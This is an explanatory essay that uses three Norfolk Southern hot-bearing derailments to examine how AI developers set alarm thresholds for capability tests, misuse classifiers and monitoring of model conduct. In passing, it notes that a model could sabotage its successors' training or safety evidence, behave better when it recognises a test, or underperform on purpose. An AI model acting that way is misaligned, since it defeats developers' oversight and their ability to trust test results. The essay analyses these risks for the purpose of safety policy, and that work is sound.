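# Who sets the alarm thresholds when AI developers monitor their own systems

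## What AI developers monitor and what an alarm threshold does

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and monitor how customers use them and how the models behave inside the company. Each kind of monitoring needs an alarm threshold, a cut-off chosen in advance for which results are bad enough to act on. The company that built the model usually sets it. US railroads likewise set their own thresholds for a much simpler device, the trackside detector that checks for overheating wheel bearings. Federal investigators have studied in detail how that arrangement can fail, which makes it a useful comparison for AI monitoring, which has a short record.

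On the evening of February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train passed one of these detectors in Salem, Ohio. The detector measured one wheel bearing at 103°F above the air temperature. A healthy bearing runs about 20 to 25°F above it, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024). A security camera near the track recorded fire and sparks coming from the bearing. The railroad's lowest alarm threshold for bearings was 170°F above the air temperature, so the crew received no alarm and continued toward East Palestine, where the train derailed about 40 minutes later. Inspectors tested the detector afterwards and found it working as intended.

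### The four parts of an alarm system

An alarm system, whether it monitors machine bearings or AI models, has four parts: a measurement, a threshold, a way to alert a person, and a response.

The measurement is usually a stand-in for the danger. A hot bearing detector uses an infrared sensor to measure the temperature of the bearing's outer surface. Heat that starts inside can take 30 to 60 minutes to show there, according to *Norfolk Southern Railway Derailment and Subsequent Hazardous Materials Release*, an illustrated digest from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US transport accident investigator. The 103°F reading was therefore probably fair for the surface but a poor guide to the temperature inside.

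A threshold is the value or described condition at which a measurement triggers a set response. The railroad Norfolk Southern used several at once. Its system responded when a bearing was more than 170°F hotter than the surrounding air, and more strongly when the difference exceeded 200°F. It also responded when a bearing was 115°F hotter than the one at the other end of the axle. Separate rules covered a rising trend or a sudden jump from one detector to the next. The Salem reading satisfied the rule for a sudden jump.

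Under that rule, a message went to a desk where one analyst per shift watched the whole railroad. A reading above 200°F would also have been broadcast automatically by radio to the locomotive cab. The message to the desk was an alert, which goes to a monitoring desk or review team and may lead only to further watching. The radio broadcast would have been an alarm, which requires someone to act at once. Escalation means passing either one to people with more authority, inside or outside the organisation.

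The response is what the rules require after an alarm. A crew that heard the radio alarm had to stop the train immediately and inspect the wheels. The Federal Railroad Administration found that, after a sudden-jump alert, the analyst was supposed to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the operations centre. The procedures set no deadline for these steps and did not require an inspection.

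Any of the four parts can fail while the others work. If Norfolk Southern had lowered its temperature threshold to 100°F but still sent the result only to the desk, the crew might well have heard nothing.

### Misses, false alarms and the time left to act

A miss is a real danger that raises no alarm, as at Salem. A false alarm is one raised without any danger, as when a train stops for a bearing that isn't faulty. With a given detector, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

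The number of false alarms for each real one depends on the base rate, meaning how common the danger is among everything the system monitors. In an invented example, one bearing in 10,000 is about to fail, and a detector catches 99% of the failing bearings but also goes off for 1% of the sound ones. Out of a million bearings, 100 are failing, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also goes off for 9,999 sound bearings. About 99 in every 100 alarms are therefore false, even though the detector classifies 99% of bearings correctly.

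Older industries can often estimate their base rates from past failures of the same component, but AI developers mostly can't. Risk estimates in nuclear engineering often draw on historical failure rates, while in advanced AI even the numerical estimates tend to come from asking experts, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

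The safety margin is the distance between the threshold and the level at which harm becomes likely. At Salem the bearing was already burning at 67°F below the lowest temperature threshold, so that bearing had no margin. Lead time is the time between an alarm and the harm it warns of. The train's crew got an alarm from the next detector roughly a minute before the derailment. An alarm at Salem would have given them about 40 minutes.

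AI developers want margin and lead time too, since safeguards take time to build. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" in its first safety policy, a margin measured by how far a model had been scaled up. In an October 2024 entry on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques.

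### What AI developers watch

The best-known kind of monitoring covers what a model can do. Developers run tests, called evaluations, for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks, or doing AI research without people. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that, for biology, specialists help write questions and testers compare the model's long answers with those of experts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices, and also tested how well the model could automate steps toward acquiring a pathogen.

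A capability test can underestimate a model if the testers do not get it to do its best. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. In the same October 2024 entry, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

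Even a well-run test may not show which side of the threshold a model is on. When Anthropic (2026) explained a rewrite of its policy in February, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in.

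Developers also monitor what customers do, usually with a classifier, a machine learning model that scores text for signs of prohibited or dangerous use. Under the safeguards that Anthropic planned in October 2024, for example, one set of classifiers would score a customer's request and the model's answer while the answer was still appearing, quickly enough to cut it off. A slower set would work afterwards, with a model that needs little computing power scanning the traffic and passing anything suspicious to a stronger model for detailed analysis. Human reviewers would handle the cases that needed judgement. Such a process may produce a misuse flag, which marks a conversation or account as possibly involving prohibited or dangerous use.

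This differs from capability testing in two ways. The volume is enormous and dangerous users are presumably rare, so the arithmetic of the bearing example applies fully. The software also blocks some answers without involving a person. In those cases, whether the alarm reaches a person matters mainly for what happens next, such as whether anyone looks at the rest of the account.

Finally, AI developers monitor how the model itself behaves, both in tests and in the company's daily work. AI companies now use their models heavily for their own research and engineering. Anthropic reasons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that, in the near term, AI sabotage is most plausible inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The company measures this risk partly through alignment assessments, which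 examine how a model tends to behave. Testers try to provoke bad behaviour and study the model's internal workings. For daily use, Anthropic's stated goal is to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees and models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes monitoring that reviews the model's activity after the fact from measures that block an action outright, such as classifiers and sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). The distinction is important because reviewing activity afterward is too late to prevent an act that nobody can undo.

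Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. A system might therefore appear safe only while it is being tested, a problem railroad engineers don't have when they measure the temperature of bearings.

### Safety frameworks

Developers write down many of these thresholds in safety frameworks, published documents that state a company's capability thresholds, tests, safeguards and decision makers. The central idea is the if-then commitment. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, called the capability threshold, the developer must have stronger safeguards in place or stop. A tripwire is a threshold fixed in advance together with the action that crossing it will trigger. If-then commitments are attractive because a company can make them before the danger exists and need not pay for the safeguards until a model's abilities require them.

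METR introduced the concept of a responsible scaling policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on September 19 that year. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, says in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

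In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish frameworks of this kind. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve developers that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

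The twelve documents differ substantially. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. xAI and Magic rely mainly on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds to stay flexible while the science is young. Many frameworks also contain a second threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as a separate step. Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer judges whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough to go ahead. The rules therefore allow a company to release a model that has crossed a capability threshold if it finds its own safeguards sufficient.

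*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review, scored twelve frameworks and found the commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell later whether it had kept its word. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%, three times the median. Five of the largest developers have since updated their frameworks. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calls the new versions fuller but notes that they sometimes still lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. Without clear decision authority, a test result can cross a threshold and nobody may know whose job it is to act.

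Anthropic has also loosened the if-then link it introduced. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the world could become less safe because the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) still described the policy as voluntary in December 2026.

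### Who sets the thresholds now

| Threshold | What the operator compares with it | Who sets it today |
|---|---|---|
| Hot bearing | A bearing's temperature, its rise, or its difference from its mate | The railroad |
| Capability | Test results and expert judgement about what a model can do | The developer |
| Deployment after safeguards | A judgement about the risk that remains | The developer |
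| Misuse | Classifier scores and reviewers' findings | The developer |
| Model conduct | Alignment tests and logs of internal use | The developer |

The railroad row is accurate as written, since the Federal Railroad Administration states that it does not regulate trackside detectors. For AI, California law and the European Union's code of practice call for large developers to define capability thresholds or risk tiers, but let the developers decide where to set them.

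On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had "made a determination" that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic had written the definition, weighed the evidence and made the ruling itself. It deserves some credit for ruling that the threshold had been met. But its own policy states that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

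A railway or an AI developer knows its own system better than anyone else, but it also pays when an alarm stops a train or delays a model. It is therefore unclear whether the operator should set the alarm threshold and, if not, who else knows enough to set it.

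## Three derailments in which heat detectors did not prevent the accident

Between February and July 2023, three Norfolk Southern trains derailed after wheel bearings overheated: at East Palestine, Ohio; New Castle, Pennsylvania; and Elliston, Virginia. A trackside detector had measured the bearing's temperature before each derailment. The alarm threshold mattered only at East Palestine. At New Castle and Elliston, the reading was above the railroad's highest threshold more than half an hour before the derailment, so a lower threshold would have made no difference.

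### East Palestine

Train 32N left Toledo, Ohio, on the afternoon of February 3 with a crew of three and 149 freight cars, including 20 tank cars of hazardous materials. The bearing that failed was on the 23rd car, a covered hopper. Investigators from the Federal Railroad Administration listed its last eleven detector readings, starting at 2:45 p.m. In the first nine, taken over five hours, the bearing was 21 to 44°F hotter than the air. Seven of the nine were above the normal range, but the readings showed no upward trend. The ninth, at Sebring, was 38°F above air temperature, slightly lower than the first. It is hard to think of a workable rule that would have stopped the train there.

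After Sebring the bearing deteriorated fast.

| Time | Place | Miles from the previous row | Bearing, above air temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:47 p.m. | Sebring | – | 38°F |
| 8:13 p.m. | Salem | 11 | 103°F; a security camera recorded fire and sparks |
| 8:46 p.m. | New Waterford | 15 | No detector; a security camera recorded the bearing glowing |
| 8:52 p.m. | East Palestine | 4 | 253°F |
| 8:54 p.m. | East Palestine | Less than 1 | Derailment |

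The railroad owned neither camera and could not see the footage at the time. It first got clear evidence of its own at 8:52:45, when the bearing passed the East Palestine detector. The alarm sounded over the cab radio 34 seconds later. The engineer was already slowing for a red signal, but the train derailed 64 seconds after the alarm.

The crew did what the rules required. Once the train had stopped, the conductor walked back, saw the fire and returned to the cab. The crew then got the dispatcher's permission to uncouple the locomotives and moved them about a mile away. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said that month, "We have no evidence that the crew did anything wrong," according to public broadcaster WHYY's account of the preliminary findings, *Here's the most thorough explanation yet for the train derailment*. Federal Railroad Administration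 investigators found no fault with the crew's training, working hours or actions.

Thirty-eight cars derailed, and three tank cars broke open and fed a fire. About 2,100 residents had to leave their homes for five days. On February 6, responders released and burned the vinyl chloride, a toxic and flammable gas, in five other tank cars because they feared an explosion. This was unnecessary, according to NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024). The local incident commander, who made the decision, had depended on Norfolk Southern officials and contractors for information about the danger, and what they provided was incomplete and misleading.

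### Why the Salem detector read low

The Salem detector was not faulty, but it measured only the surface temperature of the bearing, which can lag behind the inside temperature by half an hour or more. An accurate reading can therefore come too late. The parts of a failing bearing rub together, and the friction heats them and breaks down the lubricant, which makes the friction worse. Eventually the moving parts seize, the axle overheats, and the end of the axle inside the bearing gives way. A bearing may go from overheating to burning off within minutes, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1847* (2024), which covers New Castle.

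This makes it harder to choose a threshold. Norfolk Southern's figures of 170 and 200°F were surface temperatures, and a surface threshold has to be low enough to account for the danger already present inside the bearing.

### What the rules required after the Salem reading

The Salem reading of 103°F was well below both temperature thresholds. It probably didn't meet the rule for differences between bearings on the same axle either. That rule required a gap of 115°F, and the gap was about 80°F if the other bearing was running at a normal temperature. In the preliminary findings that WHYY reported, train operators had to act on readings from 170°F, but the Federal Railroad Administration describes readings between 170 and 200°F as going only to the monitoring desk.

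The rule for sudden jumps did apply, since the bearing had become 65°F hotter in 26 minutes. Norfolk Southern's software had separate codes for two patterns of rising temperature. Code 853 meant that several detectors in a row had shown a bearing getting hotter, and it required an inspection. The reading at Salem produced code 953, which meant a single spike and did not require an inspection.

The reason for the distinction is that one odd reading may be an error, while several rising readings from different detectors are much better evidence. But a bearing that heats slowly enough to show up at several detectors also leaves more time to act. The railroad's response was therefore weaker for a single odd reading, which could leave the least time. Confirming the Salem reading meant waiting until the train reached the next detector, 19 miles down the line at East Palestine.

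Nobody at the desk noticed the alert. The analyst on duty, who was working from home on a 12-hour shift, was dealing with readings above 200°F on three other trains at the time. There was no procedure for passing an alert to someone else if the analyst didn't respond, or for staff at the operations centre to follow if they received an email about a 953.

The Federal Railroad Administration concluded that having only one analyst may have contributed to the accident, which is plausible, but more staff would probably not have been enough. The NTSB found that seeing the alert would not have prevented the derailment, because the rules required only further watching. That finding may be a little too strong, since the procedures did tell the analyst to talk to the crew, and a crew that heard about a 65°F jump might have chosen to stop, though no rule required it. The Federal Railroad Administration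 said that a requirement to stop and inspect after a 953 might have led the crew to the failing bearing in time. Given the fire on the security video, an inspection soon after Salem would very likely have found it.

### The cost of a lower threshold, and of closer detectors

Any temperature threshold between 45 and 103°F would have separated the Salem reading from the nine before it, but such a threshold may not have been practical across the railroad. A freight car normally has eight wheel bearings, so the train's 149 cars had about 1,200. The train passed 39 detectors between its origin and the derailment. If it had 149 cars throughout, the detectors took more than 46,000 bearing readings. A rule that gave a false alarm once in every 10,000 readings would have stopped the train four or five times. To choose a threshold well, the railroad would need to know how often sound bearings reach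 80 or 100°F, and how often bearings at those temperatures go on to fail.

Placing detectors closer together is the other obvious change. Homendy said in the remarks WHYY reported, "Had there been a detector earlier, that derailment may not have occurred," but added that the Board still had to look into it. The 19-mile gap after Salem was not unusual for this route, where neighbouring detectors were 11 to 22 miles apart, according to the mileposts in the Federal Railroad Administration's list.

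A detector at New Waterford, where the bearing was already glowing, would have measured it about eight minutes before the derailment. If the surface was above 200°F by then, which seems likely though nobody measured it, the crew would have had about seven minutes to stop instead of one. An alarm closer to Salem would have given them more time, but the surface might have been cooler there, perhaps still below the alarm threshold. The detector spacing and alarm threshold that would have prevented the derailment therefore depend on each other.

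### New Castle

On May 10, three months after East Palestine, a northbound Norfolk Southern train with 213 cars passed the detector at Vale, Pennsylvania, at about 10:17 p.m. One of its bearings measured 253°F above the air temperature, the same figure as at East Palestine and well above the 200°F threshold. This time there were about 35 minutes left before the bearing failed. The detector broadcast the alarm by radio within about a minute, but neither the crew nor the desk received it.

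The Federal Railroad Administration found that the desk missed the alarm because of a maintenance error and a software rule. Two days earlier, workers had removed the detector for track work. When they reinstalled it, they swapped its wheel sensors, so it recorded northbound trains as southbound. Norfolk Southern's office software compared the direction in each report with the train's expected direction. The two didn't match, so the software classified the critical warning as "junk" and did not forward it to the analyst.

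Checking for a mismatch was reasonable, because a report that gets the train's direction wrong is suspect and data from a faulty detector can waste an analyst's time. But discarding the report without telling anyone was a mistake. The mismatch was evidence that something was wrong at Vale, and someone could have investigated it as a detector fault even if the temperature turned out to be false. With the sensors swapped, the software would presumably also have rejected an alarm for any other train that passed Vale in those two days.

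The radio broadcast should have reached the crew regardless. Investigators found a loose antenna connection on the lead locomotive, and the Vale alarm was not audible on the cab recordings. A detector at Beaver Falls, about half a mile away on a different line, used the same radio channels. Another train was passing it at the time, and it broadcast "No Defects" twice within about a minute of the Vale alarm. The crew heard that message, took it for the result from Vale and carried on.

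The crew were also busy activating the train's Trip Optimizer system, trying to restore contact with a device at the rear of the train, and talking to the dispatcher. The false all-clear probably did more harm than silence would have. Detectors normally broadcast a summary after each train, so a crew that heard nothing might have asked why.

The bearing failed at 10:52 p.m. and one car came off the rails. The crew didn't know, and the train continued for another five minutes until eight more cars derailed. Nobody was hurt. One derailed tank car contained paraffin but did not leak, and the railroad estimated the damage at about $6.1 million, according to *Norfolk Southern Railway Derailment*, the NTSB's summary of its New Castle investigation. The NTSB listed the crew's performance among the problems, along with the miswired detector and the desk's procedures, but the Federal Railroad Administration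 found no deficiency in the crew's actions. The Railroad Administration's view seems fairer, because the crew had just heard what sounded like a clean result over the radio.

Norfolk Southern had sensibly arranged for a critical alarm to reach both the cab and the analyst's desk, but the two routes failed on the same night for unrelated reasons. A loose antenna and a pair of swapped sensors can both go unnoticed until an alarm is needed. A routine test that sent a dummy alarm from the detector to the analyst's screen would probably have exposed the sensor fault, but the antenna would have needed a separate check on the locomotive.

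### Elliston

The detector, the threshold and the radio all worked at Elliston. On July 6 a loaded 105-car coal train was heading east through Virginia. At 5:29 p.m. a detector at milepost 276.3 broadcast a critical alarm for an axle on the 71st car, according to preliminary NTSB findings reported in the railroad magazine Trains (2023). The crew stopped and confirmed that a bearing was overheating.

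Dispatchers then told them to move the train 13 miles to a siding, according to CBS News. The train derailed on the way at 7:42 p.m., two hours and 13 minutes after the warning. It was at milepost 263.7, 12.6 miles beyond the detector.

Nineteen cars derailed but stayed upright, no coal spilled, and nobody was hurt. The derailment cost $288,360, according to the NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Derailment*, a summary with the same title as the one on New Castle. The Board found that the crew should have left the car at the nearest available location. It also found that the crew had been told to proceed at track speed, the normal speed for the line, which increased the damage a failed bearing could do. Neither federal rules nor the railroad's own rules required a train with a known hot bearing to go slower.

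The Board faulted the crew for not leaving the car sooner. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, the engineers' union, criticised the company for ordering the move. The evidence in the Board's summary better supports the union. The crew had stopped and correctly identified the fault, then followed an instruction that no rule prohibited. The line has a single main track there, so a stopped train blocks it. That gave the dispatchers an obvious reason to want the train in a siding, although investigators did not report the dispatchers' reasoning.

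The East Palestine derailment had drawn national attention to Norfolk Southern's hot bearings five months earlier, but the company's rules still allowed a train to continue at full speed after the crew had confirmed a hot bearing.

### What the Board concluded

The three accidents had different causes, even though the same company ran the trains and used the same kind of detector.

| | East Palestine | New Castle | Elliston |
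|---|---|---|---|
| Key reading, above air temperature | 103°F at Salem | 253°F | Above the critical threshold |
| Time from that reading to the derailment | 41 minutes | 35 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Who learned of it in time | Nobody; the desk overlooked the alert | Nobody | The crew and the dispatchers |
| Main fault | Threshold and spacing | Transmission | Response |

The columns overlap somewhat. East Palestine also had a response fault, since even an alert that someone noticed would not have stopped the train. In its 2024 statement, the NTSB blamed the late warning there on the difficulty of measuring the temperature inside a bearing, Norfolk Southern's operating procedures, and the distance between detectors, together.

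The NTSB closed the New Castle and Elliston investigations without full reports and used the evidence from both in its East Palestine investigation. After New Castle, it found federal regulation lacking in several areas, including the testing, inspection, maintenance and parameter settings of detectors, employee training, and operating procedures. The government had left these areas to the railroads, and they covered almost everything that went wrong in the three accidents.

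The Board held that nobody could say, without further research, which thresholds and detector spacing would catch failing bearings in time, so it proposed no numbers itself. It recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration get that research done and regulate how railroads use the detectors and respond to them. This caution was probably right, because one burning bearing at 103°F shows that a threshold of 170°F can miss a failure, but not how often a lower threshold would stop trains whose bearings were sound.

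Regulators had reason to set rules for responding to alerts without waiting for that research. They didn't need a study of bearing temperatures to decide that a train with a confirmed hot bearing should not travel at track speed, or that an alert should go to a second person when the first doesn't answer.

### Norfolk Southern's later rules and the Salem reading

Norfolk Southern issued a bulletin on July 7, the day after the Elliston derailment, with new requirements for responding to hot bearing detectors. CBS News reported that the company takes a much more cautious approach once a detector finds a hot bearing. The NTSB accepted that the company's changes dealt with the problems at Elliston and issued no separate recommendations for that accident.

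The company also lowered its alarm threshold from 200°F to 170°F. A separate rule requires a stop when a bearing's Kt value exceeds six. Kt measures how far one bearing's temperature stands out from those of the other bearings on the same train. Unlike a plain temperature reading, it shouldn't rise much when something warms all the bearings together, such as a long fast run.

These rules would not have stopped train 32N at Salem. The bearing was at 103°F, far below the new alarm threshold, and its Kt value was 5.8. The train's safety would again have depended on another rule, or on an analyst who decided to act without one.

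The lower temperature threshold wouldn't have changed the other two accidents either. It affects bearings between 170 and 200°F, and none of the decisive readings in the three derailments fell in that range. The lower threshold may well prevent some future accident, but these three provide no evidence that it would.

The Kt rule is harder to judge. A company shouldn't choose a threshold simply to catch its most famous miss. A threshold of 5.7 would catch that bearing but might be a bad choice for every other train. The limit of six could be a sensible compromise if many sound bearings score between five and six. To show this, Norfolk Southern would have to publish how many bearings score in that range and how many of those later fail. Without those figures, outsiders can tell only that the new limit is just above the score of the bearing that caused the disaster.

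### How far the comparison with AI goes

The faults in transmission and response carry over to AI most directly, because they have little to do with bearings. An AI developer's classifier can correctly identify a dangerous conversation, but other software can drop the result before a reviewer sees it. A manager can also allow a release to continue after a test correctly shows a dangerous ability, as the dispatchers at Elliston let the train go on. Anyone judging such a system can ask what happens to discarded results, who takes over when a reviewer doesn't respond, and what the rules prohibit once an alarm is confirmed.

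The measurements also have similar limits. A bearing's surface temperature lags behind the temperature inside, and a capability test may find less than a model can do if the testers don't draw out its full ability. Delay matters in both cases. Anthropic's laboratory trials in biology were slow, which left the company roughly in the position of a train crew that has to wait until the next detector to learn about a bearing.

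The comparison is much weaker for choosing a threshold. Temperature is a physical quantity, and two railroads that measure 103°F mean the same thing by it. Overheated bearings are also a common cause of rail accidents, so there are many failures to learn from. Engineers can study how a bearing's surface temperature relates to the damage inside. AI developers have no agreed unit for a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. They use stand-ins such as question sets and trials with novices, and experts disagree about what a given score implies for the real world. Developers also have no large record of disasters to check their thresholds against, so the kind of research the Board requested for railroads would have much less evidence to draw on.

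Finally, unlike bearings, customers and AI models can react to being monitored. A customer who learns which requests lead to a ban can reword them or open another account, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere. Norfolk Southern could publish its thresholds without making any bearing harder to catch, but an AI developer that publishes the exact settings of its misuse classifiers helps the people it is trying to detect. Outsiders who want to check those settings may therefore need private access.

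## Setting a capability threshold

Before an AI developer can set a threshold, it has to choose a harm, work out what a model would need to be able to do to cause it, and find a test for that ability. It has no ready-made measurement like a bearing's temperature. Biological weapons are a useful example because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for them.

### From a harm to a threshold

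Developers differ on how large a harm they are trying to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the higher one concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, which killed millions. A model could therefore fall well short of the higher threshold and still help someone kill thousands of people. Only the lower threshold would cover that case.

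The developer also has to decide which kinds of harm to cover. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that these criteria leave out any danger that nobody has yet named and learned to measure. A company can't enforce a threshold for something it can't measure, but the objection is fair, because a danger can be just as serious when no test for it exists. OpenAI does keep a second list of areas it is still studying, and in its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that list included nuclear and radiological weapons, and models that perform badly on purpose. Other developers do little better, with most of the twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers'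 Frontier Safety Frameworks* scoring near zero for commitments to look for unknown risks.

The next step is to find the ability that would make the harm more likely, which depends on who the attacker is and what stops that attacker today. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a weapon that already exists. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help them. The higher threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes that wants to make a new weapon. Anthropic thinks such a team still needs one of the few hundred world-leading specialists to guide the work, and a model crosses this threshold if it can take the specialist's place.

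If the developer is wrong about what holds attackers back, it will test for the wrong thing. Anthropic adopted the current wording of the higher threshold in May 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that it now covers only the replacement of scarce experts and ignores other routes to a new weapon. Anthropic has corrected a mistake of this kind before. Its first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had originally considered, did not call for them, and it turned the trigger into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing. The company says it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were.

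The developer then needs a test that stands in for the ability, since it can't ask people to build a weapon. The cheapest is a set of exam-style questions that a computer can mark. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, such question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They are the only kind of test whose results outsiders can easily compare between companies and over time. But they measure what a model knows, and a person trying to make a weapon may lack something else, such as laboratory skill or the judgement to tell a good plan from a bad one. Trials in which people work with the model come closer to measuring the real ability, but they are slow, expensive and hard to grade.

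Once a developer has a test, it can set the threshold as either a number or a description. A number makes the company's behaviour predictable, because anyone who sees the score knows what should follow. But it also ties the company to one test, which may be too easy or soon out of date. Anthropic gave this as a reason for dropping fixed tests in 2024. It said its best tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve each one in advance, and that a fixed test could miss new risks or trigger too early. Since then, the company has relied on written arguments about whether a model has reached a described level of ability. This is more flexible, but the result depends on who judges the argument.

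The last step is to set an alert level below the threshold, so that the developer has time to prepare. Google DeepMind has done this most explicitly. It calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets lower "alert thresholds" for its tests. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. It added safeguards as a precaution and continued testing.

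The alert should be set far enough below the threshold to allow for how fast models improve between tests and how long the safeguards take to build. It also needs a required response. Without one, it will be no more useful than the message about the Salem bearing, which nobody at Norfolk Southern's desk had to act on. Anthropic has acknowledged that it may make sense to supplement its threshold on automated AI research with earlier or more easily measured ones that carry milder requirements. The same would make sense in biology, where a wide gap separates a student copying a known weapon from a well-funded team designing a new one.

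### The thresholds of four developers

Three of the four companies below describe their biology thresholds in words. xAI used a number.

| Developer and version | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Takes the place of the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need for a new weapon |
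| OpenAI, April 2025 | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Gives people with low to medium resources help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | Answers at least 1 in 20 restricted queries | None |

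Anthropic and OpenAI each set two similar levels of danger. The lower covers helping novices with known weapons, and the upper covers helping experts or well-funded teams with new ones. OpenAI applies the same division outside biology. It calls the lower level High, for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the upper level Critical, for abilities that could open new ones. Google DeepMind has one level, which is worded in terms of expected harm and so depends on how likely an attack is as well as what the model can do.

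xAI's number is a different sort of threshold. It concerns how often a model answers queries about subjects such as biological weapons that it is supposed to refuse. A model that knows nothing about biology would pass, and so would an extremely knowledgeable one that reliably refuses. The figure therefore measures the safeguards and not the ability. That is worth measuring, but it can't tell the company when a model has become dangerous enough to need better safeguards, or how much damage a thief who removed them could do.

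The verbal thresholds depend on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", so two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results meet them. In practice, developers have often decided by asking whether they can rule the ability out. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it turned on stronger protections, a step it called precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. OpenAI used almost the same wording about hacking in August 2026. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments of an upcoming model called Astra, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities".

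Requiring a company to rule out a dangerous capability is better than waiting for proof that a model has crossed the line, because a weak test then leads the company to be cautious rather than carry on. But nearly any powerful model might fail to meet this requirement, so the company will be tempted to relax the standard of proof once caution becomes expensive.

A threshold that includes numbers can still require judgment. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automation. In Anthropic's example of the second condition, if models normally advance by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale each year, a doubled pace would mean two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold increase.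 To apply this condition, someone still has to estimate the normal pace and decide how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. The July revision addressed the case where overall progress is steady but would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It had run into similar trouble in February, when it wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

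### What a numerical threshold can prove

xAI's limit of 1 in 20 looks easy to check. A tester sends the model some restricted queries and counts the answers. But a short run of refusals could be luck, so the tester needs to know how many queries are enough.

Suppose the model really does answer exactly 1 restricted query in 20. The chance that it refuses any one query is then 0.95, and the chance that it refuses *n* independent queries in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 20, the tester needs a run of refusals so long that a model at the limit would produce it no more than 5% of the time:

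0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

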